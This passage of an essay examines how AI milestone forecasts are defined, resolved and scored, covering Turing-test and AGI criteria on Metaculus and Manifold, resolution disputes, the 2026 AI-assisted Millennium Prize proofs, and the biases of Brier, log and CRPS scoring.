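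Other evidence also suggests that the gap has narrowed but not clearly closed under hard questioning. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 tests across six tasks, including conversation. In October 2025, seven months after the GPT-4.5 result, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was still May 2029.

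Whether the Loebner criterion has been met remains arguable. A judge who cares about the general ability to pass as human could accept the existing studies, while one who wants 25 minutes with experts could reasonably refuse.

The "unified" clause makes it harder to combine results from separate tests. Jones and Bergen had to replace GPT-4.5 in their 15-minute games because OpenAI had withdrawn it, so the model with their best Turing test result can no longer be tested on Montezuma's Revenge. To settle the question by demonstration, someone has to run all four tests on one system before its developer retires it.

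### The harder questions

Metaculus has a second question, about the first "general" AI system, with tougher criteria. The 2022 forecasting tournament combined criteria from both questions to define "advanced AI". Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, includes the tournament's version. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a copy of the second Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which preserves the question's older wording.

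| | Weakly general AI | General AI | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Loebner-type Turing test | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Two-hour adversarial Turing test |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Winograd-style test and SAT mathematics | 90% average on a test covering many subjects | "High competency" across diverse fields |
| Coding | None | 90% on interview-level problems, counting one answer to each | "High competency" on interview-level problems |
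| Physical or game task | Montezuma's Revenge | Assembling a detailed model car | Montezuma's Revenge |
| Median date | September 2027 | November 2030 | 2060 (superforecasters, 2022) |

Metaculus's question on general AI includes a Turing test in which the judges must try to identify the computer by asking difficult questions. One successful demonstration is enough, provided Metaculus administrators think the test was well designed. The question also requires a robot to follow written instructions to build a 1:8 scale model Ferrari or something equivalent.

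The criteria have changed since people began forecasting. The older wording required at least 75% on every subject in the knowledge test as well as a 90% average. By March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, only the average remained. Dropping the minimum made the criteria easier to meet, because a score below 75% on one subject no longer ruled a system out. Part of any difference between medians from before and after the change may therefore come from the new wording.

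The two questions also differ in when the author and two experts can vote on the outcome. For weakly general AI, they vote only if people disagree about a system. For general AI, their vote is a separate way to resolve the question, so on a literal reading they could declare the milestone reached even if no system has been shown to pass all four tests.

### Precise tests and human judges

The tournament's question about whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists depends entirely on one person's judgment. Superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The experts' 9% forecast for 2030 came from only five AI specialists, and the spread of their answers roughly tripled during the tournament, while the superforecasters' answers converged.

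Because the answer depends on Bostrom's judgment, the question can adapt as the idea of AGI changes. If a system passed every existing test but couldn't hold down a job, he could decline to call it AGI. But participants also had to predict how Bostrom would judge and whether he would be alive to do so. He was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100. Unless someone else may answer for him, the 74.8% forecast seems to reflect participants' views about AGI without accounting for his lifespan.

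Appointing a group of judges doesn't remove the difficulty. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required agreement among "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet because they considered such experts biased. Another bet against it because of two requirements, the game Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified" clause. That trader may well have expected AI to progress quickly but noticed that nobody would bother to run some of the tests.

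Precise criteria leave less to the judge's discretion, but they can stop measuring what the question was meant to find out. For example, the Turing test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness", according to Bergen, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. The winning models made human mistakes, and lack of knowledge was one of the better clues that a witness was human. In 1950 a machine had to become more capable to pass, but now it may have to hide some of its abilities, such as recalling the exact population of Norway.

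The tournament gives a rough idea of how far a milestone's tests can differ from its intended meaning. Superforecasters gave advanced AI, as defined by the four tests, a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. In a survey afterwards, they gave only a 13% chance by 2070 to AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that changes the world as profoundly. Someone who held both views would see at least a 37% chance that AI passes the tests by 2060 but AGI in the survey's sense hasn't arrived by 2070. The comparison is imprecise, because more people answered the survey and it offered no reward for accuracy. Hadshar also finds that the participants' views were inconsistent with one another, though a few careless answers can't easily explain a gap this large.

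### Whether these are forecasts of AGI

Critics complain that people quote the Metaculus dates as forecasts of AGI without mentioning the criteria. The tests in those criteria are all short, so a system could pass them without being able to manage a project for a month. A very capable system might also fail the Turing test by admitting that it is an AI, which Jones and Bergen note a model would do unless suitably instructed.

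The forecasting sites add to the confusion. Metaculus has a follow-up to its weakly general AI question about how many months will pass between "a (weak) AGI" and superintelligence. The harder question's web address includes the phrase "date of artificial general intelligence". Manifold's *AGI When?* market sets the year on the site's large AI clock, and it resolves on a Turing test alone. Traders in another Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves Metaculus's harder question won't deserve to be called AGI. That market is tiny and its creator decides the answer, so the figure only suggests that some forecasters share the complaint.

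Defenders can reply that any question with a checkable answer will be narrower than AGI, which people use to mean several different things. The question's title includes the word "weakly", and anyone can read the criteria. A narrow question can still be informative if its event tends to come before the larger one. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues similarly that forecasting tournaments are good at tracking "short-run, objectively verifiable events" that may lead to long-run dangers.

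The reply works only if forecasters answer the question as written, and it isn't clear how many do. It also assumes that the remaining tests measure something about AI's abilities, which was more plausible in 2020 than it is now. For someone who reads the criteria closely, the September 2027 median is largely a guess about when somebody will test the same model on an old video game and in a long Turing test, and whether three people will accept the results.

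## How outcomes are judged and why judgements are disputed

Metaculus now advises against arrangements like the three-person vote on weakly general AI. In its guide, it tells question writers to leave every decision to the site's administrators, and it turns down most questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Other sites leave the decision to the person who wrote the question, to company staff or to a vote among the owners of a cryptocurrency, so one site can resolve a question as "yes" and another as "no" after the same event.

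### Who decides

On Metaculus, an administrator compares what happened with the resolution criteria and enters the answer. Metaculus likens the criteria to a legal contract, because forecasters relied on them when they chose to take part. The wording usually takes priority over what the writer probably meant and over any background notes on the page. Anyone who disagrees can appeal to the same team of administrators by tagging them in a comment. The administrators demand stronger evidence if the question has already closed and nobody raised the problem while it was open. They can change an answer if they find it was wrong given the information available at the time. For a few especially important questions, Metaculus names a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority over the answer.

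On Manifold, the person who created a market decides how it resolves. Creators can use their own judgement, according to Manifold's FAQ, so people can ask subjective questions, such as whether the creator will enjoy something. Traders who object can complain to the moderators. Under Manifold's rules, moderators correct an answer that everyone agrees is wrong but leave one that is defensible, "even if poorly". A creator who profits heavily from an ambiguous decision normally gets only a warning the first time. If the criteria are unclear and the creator has disappeared, three moderators must agree on an answer or cancel the market.

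Real-money markets mostly rely on either staff or token holders to decide outcomes. Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, decides outcomes itself, usually within minutes according to the trading website NexusFi. Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, lets anyone propose an answer by putting up a $750 bond. If nobody challenges the proposal, it stands. If a dispute persists, holders of a token called UMA vote, and those with more tokens have more votes.

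These voters may have money on the outcome. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal analysis of blockchain records, which found that some token holders who ruled on disputes also held positions in the same markets. The process can also be slow. One market, on whether the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit, had $242 million in trades. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the answer changed from "yes" to "no" after nine days of disputes.

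### Questions that end without an answer

Metaculus calls a question ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, for instance because news reports conflict. It annuls a question if the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them, or if one of the question's assumptions turned out to be false. Before April 2023 it used "ambiguous" for both. Neither kind of question counts towards anyone's score.

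When Manifold's moderators cancel a market, everyone gets back the play money they put in but loses any profits they had already taken. Someone who bought shares for 100 and sold them for 150 has to return the extra 50 and can end up with a negative balance. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends a partial result instead for events that only partly happened. The creator can count the event as "75% YES", for example, and each "yes" share then pays three-quarters of its full value.

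One question in AI Digest's 2025 survey could not be scored. OpenAI's 2023 risk framework rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including the ability to persuade people. Respondents forecast whether the persuasion rating would rise from medium to high, and their median forecast was 40%. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, and the organisers recorded the outcome as not applicable, as Epoch AI reports.

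The organisers' decision was fairer than resolving the question as "no", which a literal reader could have argued for because the rating never rose to high. A "no" would have rewarded people who doubted that AI would become more persuasive, when OpenAI had only stopped rating persuasiveness. Another weakness of the question was that OpenAI rated its own models, so forecasters had to predict what the company would be willing to report as well as what its models could do.

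### When the measurement changes

The same survey asked about OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 60%. Epoch AI first reported the outcome as 66.3%, then changed it to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. This revision doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6.

The benchmark also changed during the year. Its maintainers altered most of the tasks in July, and about a tenth depend on live web pages. The forecasters' starting score of 24.5% and the final score of 72.6% therefore come from somewhat different tests. FrontierMath had a similar problem, because the starting score of about 25% came from OpenAI's testing of its o3 model and the final 40.7% from Epoch AI's testing. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 18.7%. Measured from that score, AI gained 22 points over the year, compared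 with about 16 when calculated from the survey's figures.

Out-of-date information in a question can also distort forecasts. The survey asked forecasters to predict the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, and gave $4.7 billion as the current level. The OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning about $6.4 billion a year. The median forecast was $16 billion, or 3.4 times the figure in the survey. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old baseline may explain around 40% of the gap between the forecast and the actual $30.4 billion. The resolution was correct, but the size of the error probably overstates how badly the forecasters judged growth.

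### Early announcements and late disclosures

Two companies announced AI results on the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, each graded by different judges. On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had earned 35 of 42 points, exactly enough for gold, according to three former medallists who graded its answers for the company. Google DeepMind announced the same score on 21 July, but the olympiad's official coordinators had marked its answers. A forecasting question that accepted a credible company announcement could resolve on 19 July, while one that required official marking could not resolve until 21 July.

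Neither result counted under some older conditions. The IMO Grand Challenge, which AI researchers launched in 2019, required an open-source program, released before the contest, that wrote machine-checkable proofs. Both companies' systems were closed and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so a market that copied those conditions would have stayed open. Neither system won a medal, because only human contestants can. But the AI Forecast Ledger and the organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament both accepted a gold-level score, which is surely what most forecasters had in mind.

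A market's outcome can depend on whether its deadline applies to an event or to the event's confirmation. In 2026, Polymarket users bet on whether the company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any Bitcoin by 31 May. It sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May but disclosed this only on 1 June, as The Defiant (2026) reports. The probability of "yes" rose to 81%. Polymarket then announced that the date of confirmation would count, and the price of "yes" fell to almost zero, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*. Traders twice challenged a proposed "no", which sent the dispute to the token holders.

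By default, Metaculus uses the date an event happened, even if the evidence arrives later. Markets on the release of an AI model also need a rule for which date counts, because companies often give a model to selected users before they announce it or open it to everyone.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous mathematics problems. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only the Poincaré conjecture. In November 2025, forecasters had given a 38% chance that AI would solve the next one, in answer to a question by isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*

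On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The proof shows that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He developed it with Claude, according to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified both results.

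Many people would say that AI has now solved two Millennium problems, but the questions about this milestone resolve at very different times:

| What the question requires | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| A verified public solution with substantial help from AI | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| A peer-reviewed paper that credits the AI | When a journal publishes one | When someone writes one and a journal publishes it |
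| A Clay prize | September 2028 at the earliest | November 2028 at the earliest |
| Payment of the money | Up to 90 days after the winner hears of the award | The same |

Published accounts differ on who deserves credit for the Navier–Stokes result. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI in its headline but "mathematicians at OpenAI" in its summary. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges joint work by mathematicians and AI models.

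There is also a dispute about earlier work. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent almost a year on related problems, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex extensively. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that it launched its agents after hearing rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI said that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release, but could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models.

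How independently the AI worked doesn't matter for a question that asks only for substantial help from AI, but it matters a great deal for Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast was December 2035 when 17 people had answered. As many as 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once, and they reached the solution in about 88 hours. A judge could reasonably call that independent, since choosing a problem and starting the agents is different from helping with the proof. A stricter judge would want to know what the mathematicians contributed.

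Creators of Manifold markets also have to decide how much human help to allow. *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* lets people design, train and prompt the model but requires the whole argument to come from the AI. *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* requires that the AI receive credit as the principal solver. A trader on a similar market, *Will Artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2050?*, asked whether human work with significant AI assistance would count. The Riemann proof, which a mathematician developed with Claude, may be such a case, and the creator will have to decide from whatever Alpöge reveals about who did what.

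Two Manifold markets on when AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem have titles that differ only in capitalization, but they date the solution differently. *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* uses the year of the first public paper, even a preprint. *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* uses the year of the peer-reviewed paper. If a journal publishes the Navier–Stokes proof in 2027, the correct answer will be 2026 in the first market and 2027 in the second. Both markets also allow an officially accepted submission to the Clay Institute as evidence, but the institute doesn't take submissions.

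The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to be published first in a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute or another outlet that the institute approves. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the result. If the institute thinks the solution merits detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the field. The institute decides on the prize after the committee reports.

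Even if a journal had published the Navier–Stokes proof on the day of OpenAI's announcement, the two-year wait after publication would last until September 2028. The Riemann proof is further from qualifying because Alpöge posted it as computer code without a conventional paper, as TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from 4 December, celebrates the announcement but defends the "unhurried nature" of the evaluation. The institute wants mathematicians to understand the proof, which a computer check alone can't ensure. The only precedent is the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman posted his proof in 2002 and 2003, and the institute announced his prize in 2010.

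Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* lists a real-money contract that pays only if the institute announces an award. Traders at one point gave a 13% chance of an award before 2028. The institute's rules require a solution to have been in print for two years, so the winning solution would have needed to be published by the end of 2025. Those traders either expected the institute to change its rules or had not read them.

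The contract also requires "a positive proof as originally stated, not a counterexample or disproof". This could exclude the Navier–Stokes result even if it wins the prize. The institute poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI's system proved the two in which a flow breaks down. The institute's rules allow a full prize for an answer in either direction. A trader who bet on "yes" could argue that OpenAI gave a positive proof of an official statement, and one who bet on "no" could reply that it disproved smoothness. The proof also uses a smooth outside force, which the official statement permits. Howlett (2026), in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, reports that the result solves the problem as written but not as many experts imagine it.

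Manifold's *For which of the Millennium Prize Problems* sets a still narrower condition by requiring someone to accept the million dollars. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize, but the institute could still offer it to the mathematicians involved, or share it with people whose earlier published insights were crucial. Perelman turned down his prize, so the Poincaré conjecture would have been a "no" in the Manifold market and a "yes" under the Solflare contract.

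### Practices that reduce disputes

A question writer can prevent many disputes by naming the deciding source and stating what happens if that source changes or disappears. Metaculus's checklist for writers includes whether they want a forecast of the source's verdict or of the "true answer", which is the default. One more sentence in the 2025 survey could have covered the possibility that OpenAI would drop a risk category. A benchmark question also needs to specify the version of the test, who will run it, and the last date on which a correction can change the answer.

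Question writers should also decide whether an event counts when it happens or when the public learns of it. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem on 5 September, three days before the announcement, so a market with a 6 September deadline could have led to the same dispute as the Bitcoin market. Any necessary clarification should come early. Metaculus tries to avoid clarifications that substantially change an open question's meaning, because they penalise people who answered the original version.

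The judges should have no stake in the outcome, and the question should name them at the start. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a private bet from 2016 about cultured meat in restaurants. The two sides eventually needed an arbiter to settle what "regularly sells" meant. Two sides can agree on an arbiter more easily before either knows which reading will win. As a related safeguard, the Solflare contract bars employees of its named sources from trading.

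A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* agrees that the average Manifold market is far too vague, but argues that many people wouldn't bother to ask questions if they had to be as precise as Metaculus. Vague wording does less harm when the judge publishes reasons, because readers can see which interpretation the judge used. The organisers of the 2025 survey published their reasoning for each resolution. The Clay Institute keeps its deliberations confidential, normally for fifty years, and gives no explanation to the people whose solutions it evaluates, so traders may never find out why if it declines to award a prize for either of the 2026 proofs.

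## How forecasts are scored and how unresolved questions bias the result

Once a question has an answer, a scoring rule turns each forecast into a number. The rule has to reward honesty, but the most obvious rule, which scores a forecast by the probability it gave to whatever happened, doesn't. With it, a forecast of 80% scores 0.8 if the event occurs and 0.2 if it doesn't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* applies this rule to whether a fair die will land on six. An honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 per roll on average, while a forecast of 5% scores 0.80 and a forecast of 0% would score even higher.

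A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score, the log score and the CRPS (continuous ranked probability score) are all proper.

### The three scoring rules

The Brier score of a forecast on a yes-or-no question is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Always saying 50% gives 0.25, and picking probabilities at random gives 0.33 on average.

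To see why honesty pays, suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p. The event happens with probability q, which gives a score of (1 − p)², and otherwise the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is zero only if the forecaster states the exact probability, q, so any other answer makes the expected score worse. The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on the forecast. It is the expected score for someone who knows and states q, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance.

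The log score uses the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With the sign reversed, so that lower is better, it is called the log loss:

log loss = −ln(probability given to what happened)

The expected loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Setting its derivative with respect to p to zero gives q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), so p = q.

The two rules can give very different pictures of the same mistake. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Their scores, and the scores they would have had if no AI had reached gold, are:

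| | Superforecasters (2.3%) | Experts (8.6%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, gold | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Log loss, gold | 3.77 | 2.45 | 1.32 |
| Brier score, no gold | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Log loss, no gold | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The Brier score depends on how many percentage points the forecast was from the outcome. Both forecasts were more than 90 points away from 100%, so both scored close to the worst possible 1. The gap in log loss depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. The experts' probability was 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters', so the gap was the natural logarithm of 3.7, or about 1.32. A forecast of 0.01% would have had a Brier score of 0.9998, barely worse than the superforecasters', but a log loss of 9.21. Log loss has no upper limit, and it is infinite if something happens after a forecast of 0%.

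The choice between the Brier score and the log score affects how much one bad miss counts in a long record. Saying 70% instead of 60% for an event that happens lowers a forecaster's Brier score by 0.07 and their log loss by 0.15. The superforecasters would need two such improvements to make up their deficit on the gold-medal question under the Brier score, and nine under the log score.

Metaculus uses log scores because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences, where the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters. To prevent infinite penalties, it only accepts forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. Mistaken resolutions also do more damage under the log score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that if judges resolve a constant share of questions incorrectly, forecasters can improve their log scores by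 avoiding extreme probabilities, even when they are sure of the truth.

For a date or a quantity, the usual counterpart of the Brier score is the CRPS. The forecast is a curve F(t), the stated probability that the event will have happened by time t. The formula is

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − o(t))² dt

where o(t) is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. In other words, the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for the question "Will it have happened by t?" over every possible t. If the range of dates is rescaled to have length 1, as Metaculus did in its AI analysis, the CRPS is an average of those Brier scores.

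If a question covers five years and the event happens in year three, a forecaster who gave each year 20% has running totals of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The Brier scores at the end of each year are 0.04, 0.16, 0.16, 0.04 and 0, which average 0.08. A forecaster who was certain of year four scores 0.20, and one who was certain of year five scores 0.40. The log score gives both of these forecasters the same infinite penalty because it uses only the probability they gave to year three, which was zero. Many users in a Metaculus survey found it odd that a near miss gets no credit, but opinion was split and the site kept the log score for dates.

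### What to compare a score with

A Brier score means little unless the reader knows how hard the questions were. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events that each have a 5% chance of happening. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses, and scores about 0.125. Another has no special insight into the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses, and scores about 0.10. The second score is lower, and therefore better, although predicting the rare events perfectly is arguably more impressive.

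Forecasters can also improve their average score by choosing easy questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 should expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly.

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, doesn't solve this problem. In another example from Paleka and colleagues, 100 cardinals meet to elect a pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since one in 100 is elected. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else looks badly calibrated, because one of the five, or 20%, won. The second forecast is still more useful, and it has a better Brier score (0.0085 against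 0.0099).

Comparing forecasts with a baseline, a simple forecast of the same questions, is therefore more informative. Always saying 50% is the easiest baseline to beat. A "no change" baseline predicts that a quantity will keep its latest value and that nothing unusual will happen. A trend baseline extends the recent rate of change. The last two differ greatly in AI. On the OSWorld computer-use benchmark, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 12.6 points too low, while "no change" would have been 48 points too low. Beating "no change" on a fast-improving benchmark takes no special insight, so the trend is a better test.

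On other subjects, a forecast of "no change" can be surprisingly hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that individual forecasters did not beat either "no change" or the trend across the 38 resolved questions of the 2022 tournament, which also covered climate technology and weapons. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. The median forecast did about one standard deviation better than individuals, but there is only weak evidence that it beat "no change" and none that it beat the trend.

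Metaculus builds comparisons into its scores. On a yes-or-no question, its baseline score compares a forecast with 50%:

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ of the probability given to what happened)

A forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6% would have scored −254 and the superforecasters' 2.3% would have scored −444. The peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question. If the superforecasters and the experts had been the only participants, the experts would have scored +132 and the superforecasters −132. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so they adjust for difficulty, but they also depend on who else takes part, so a mediocre forecaster can score well against weak competitors.

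Metaculus averages both scores over the whole time the question was due to be open. If a question resolves early, the remaining days count as zero, which surprises people who correctly predicted an early event and got a small score. The site's example is a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only in 2030. If only the days before resolution counted, forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Sempere and Lawsen prove that the score then used by another site, Good Judgment Open, wasn't proper, and that people could gain by entering much higher probabilities than they believed.

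### Why early results make good forecasters look too slow

Questions about when something will happen create a separate problem if they are scored before all of them have resolved. Imagine 100 AI milestones, each with the same chance of arriving every year and a median date ten years away. The yearly chance is 6.7%, because 0.933 to the tenth power is about 0.5. Suppose the forecasters know this, so their forecasts are exactly right.

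After five years, the share of milestones still outstanding is the square root of 0.5, or 71%, so about 29 of the 100 have arrived. All 29 came before their median dates, because none of those dates has passed yet. On average they took 2.4 years instead of the predicted ten. Someone who examines only these 29 will conclude that the predicted dates were more than seven years too late.

The distortion shrinks only gradually as more questions resolve:

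| Years since the forecast | Milestones reached | Of these, before the median date | Share that look "early" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 | 29 | 100% |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 20 | 75 | 50 | 67% |
| 40 | 94 | 50 | 53% |

The remedy is to score every question as of the same date. At five years, the forecasts imply a 29% chance that each milestone has been reached, and 29 of the 100 have been. The forecasters are therefore perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.207. Scoring the same forecasts only on the milestones that had been reached would give a Brier score of 0.50, twice as bad as the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

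*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) shows the effect with 100,000 simulated events and a forecaster who knows every probability. Whenever Lehmann checked the record before the last deadline, the perfect forecaster's probabilities looked too low. The bias also appears in Metaculus's data on all subjects. Of 2,018 yes-or-no questions that had resolved by August 2024, 35 had deadlines after that month. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. These 35 questions were 1.7% of the total, but including them made events seem 1.47 percentage points more frequent at any given forecast probability.

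Deleting questions that resolved early doesn't remove the bias if their deadlines have since passed, because it removes correct "yes" answers and keeps the "no" answers. The checker should choose questions by whether their deadlines had passed by the date of the check. The direction of the bias also depends on the wording. Paleka and colleagues use the example of whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. If someone had asked this in 2021, the question could have resolved only as "no" before 2026.

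The Olympiad question has this problem too. Forecasters had to predict the year in which an AI would win gold, so the question was among the 38 with known outcomes only because gold came early. If no AI had won gold by 2025, the question would still be open, and nobody would have credited the superforecasters for their low probability. But they also underestimated AI on three benchmarks where they had to predict a score rather than a year, so the bias can't explain their whole record.

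Scoring on a fixed date requires a probability for that date, but forecasters often give probabilities for only a few dates. In February 2023, Levermore (2023) checked all 32 narrow tasks from a 2016 survey of AI researchers and counted ten as achieved. Levermore had to convert answers such as "10% within three years and 50% within ten" into a probability for a date in between, and used the lower probability, which made the researchers look more cautious than they were. Lehmann recommends collecting a full distribution over time, which would give a probability for any date.

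The checker also needs to choose the date before looking at the results. A check in December 2026, just after AI solved many open problems in mathematics, would make forecasters who were cautious about mathematics look worse than a check in June would, even though both would treat unresolved questions correctly.

Some forecasts of unscheduled events really are biased in the opposite direction. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, compared 775 Metaculus questions with scheduled answers, such as who would win an election, with 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. They used only questions whose deadlines had passed. When forecasters gave a 25% chance, scheduled events happened 23.2% of the time and unscheduled events 17.1% of the time. Forecasters were close to perfectly calibrated on scheduled events but overestimated how often unscheduled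 ones would happen.

Hoga and Lehmann attribute the bias to impatience, because a correct "yes" can earn points soon, while a correct "no" earns them only at the deadline. Suppose someone believes an event has a 20% chance of happening in the first year and a 30% chance of happening in the second, for a total of 50%. Suppose they also value a score received after one year 1.5 times as much as one received after two. Under the Brier score, they maximize the value they expect from their score by forecasting 54.5% instead of 50%. When the question asks for a date, the same distortion shifts the whole probability curve earlier.

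The gap remained when Hoga and Lehmann reweighted the questions to balance their topics and when they compared each forecaster's answers on scheduled and unscheduled questions, but its cause is less clear. Unscheduled questions tend to be about dramatic events, even within one topic, and people may overestimate how likely such events are. Metaculus points also have little value outside the site, so it seems unlikely that many users skew their forecasts to get points sooner. Only about 3% of the forecasts on unscheduled events concerned AI, so the finding doesn't show that Metaculus users expect AI milestones too early.

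### Why fifty questions may be worth only six

Many AI milestones depend on the same things, such as the supply of chips, investment and a few research ideas. If one milestone arrives early, others probably will too.

Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Each of fifty milestones has a 70% chance of arriving by the deadline if progress is fast, and a 30% chance if it is slow. A forecaster who can't tell which will happen correctly gives each milestone a 50% chance. If the milestones were independent, between 22 and 28 of them would arrive about two times in three. But they all depend on the speed of progress, so about 35 arrive if it is fast and about 15 if it is slow, and the total falls between 22 and 28 only about one time in forty. Someone who checks the results will nearly always think the forecaster was badly wrong about the speed of AI progress.

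Statisticians describe this with an effective number of questions. If n questions have the same correlation ρ with one another, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The correlation in this example is 0.16, so the fifty questions are worth about 5.7. Adding questions barely helps, because five hundred would be worth only 6.2. Nobody knows the true correlation among AI milestones, and it is surely higher among mathematics benchmarks than between a benchmark and a new law.

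Correlation also lets a forecaster win a contest by gambling. If someone in the example says 70% for every milestone, their expected Brier score is 0.21 if progress is quick and 0.37 if it is slow, whereas the honest forecaster always gets 0.25. The gambler does worse on average but beats the honest forecaster half the time. Among many contestants, the top places will go mostly to people who gambled and were lucky. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest on general news, who admitted to something like this, saying, "I tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning".

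Metaculus can give less weight to tournament questions that are highly correlated with others. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasts each time, so that one large event can't determine the whole result. For AI forecasts, this takes a long time. Someone who predicted rapid progress in 2022 and did well on thirty benchmark questions by 2025 has shown good judgement about one period of rapid progress, but perhaps not about much else.

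### Metaculus's record on AI

People have argued about Metaculus's accuracy on AI since at least July 2021, when the forecaster Charles Dillon examined 64 resolved AI questions. Forecasters had to predict a date for seven of them, a number for 16, and whether a development would occur by a deadline for 41. Dillon used the community prediction, Metaculus's combined forecast, from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious.

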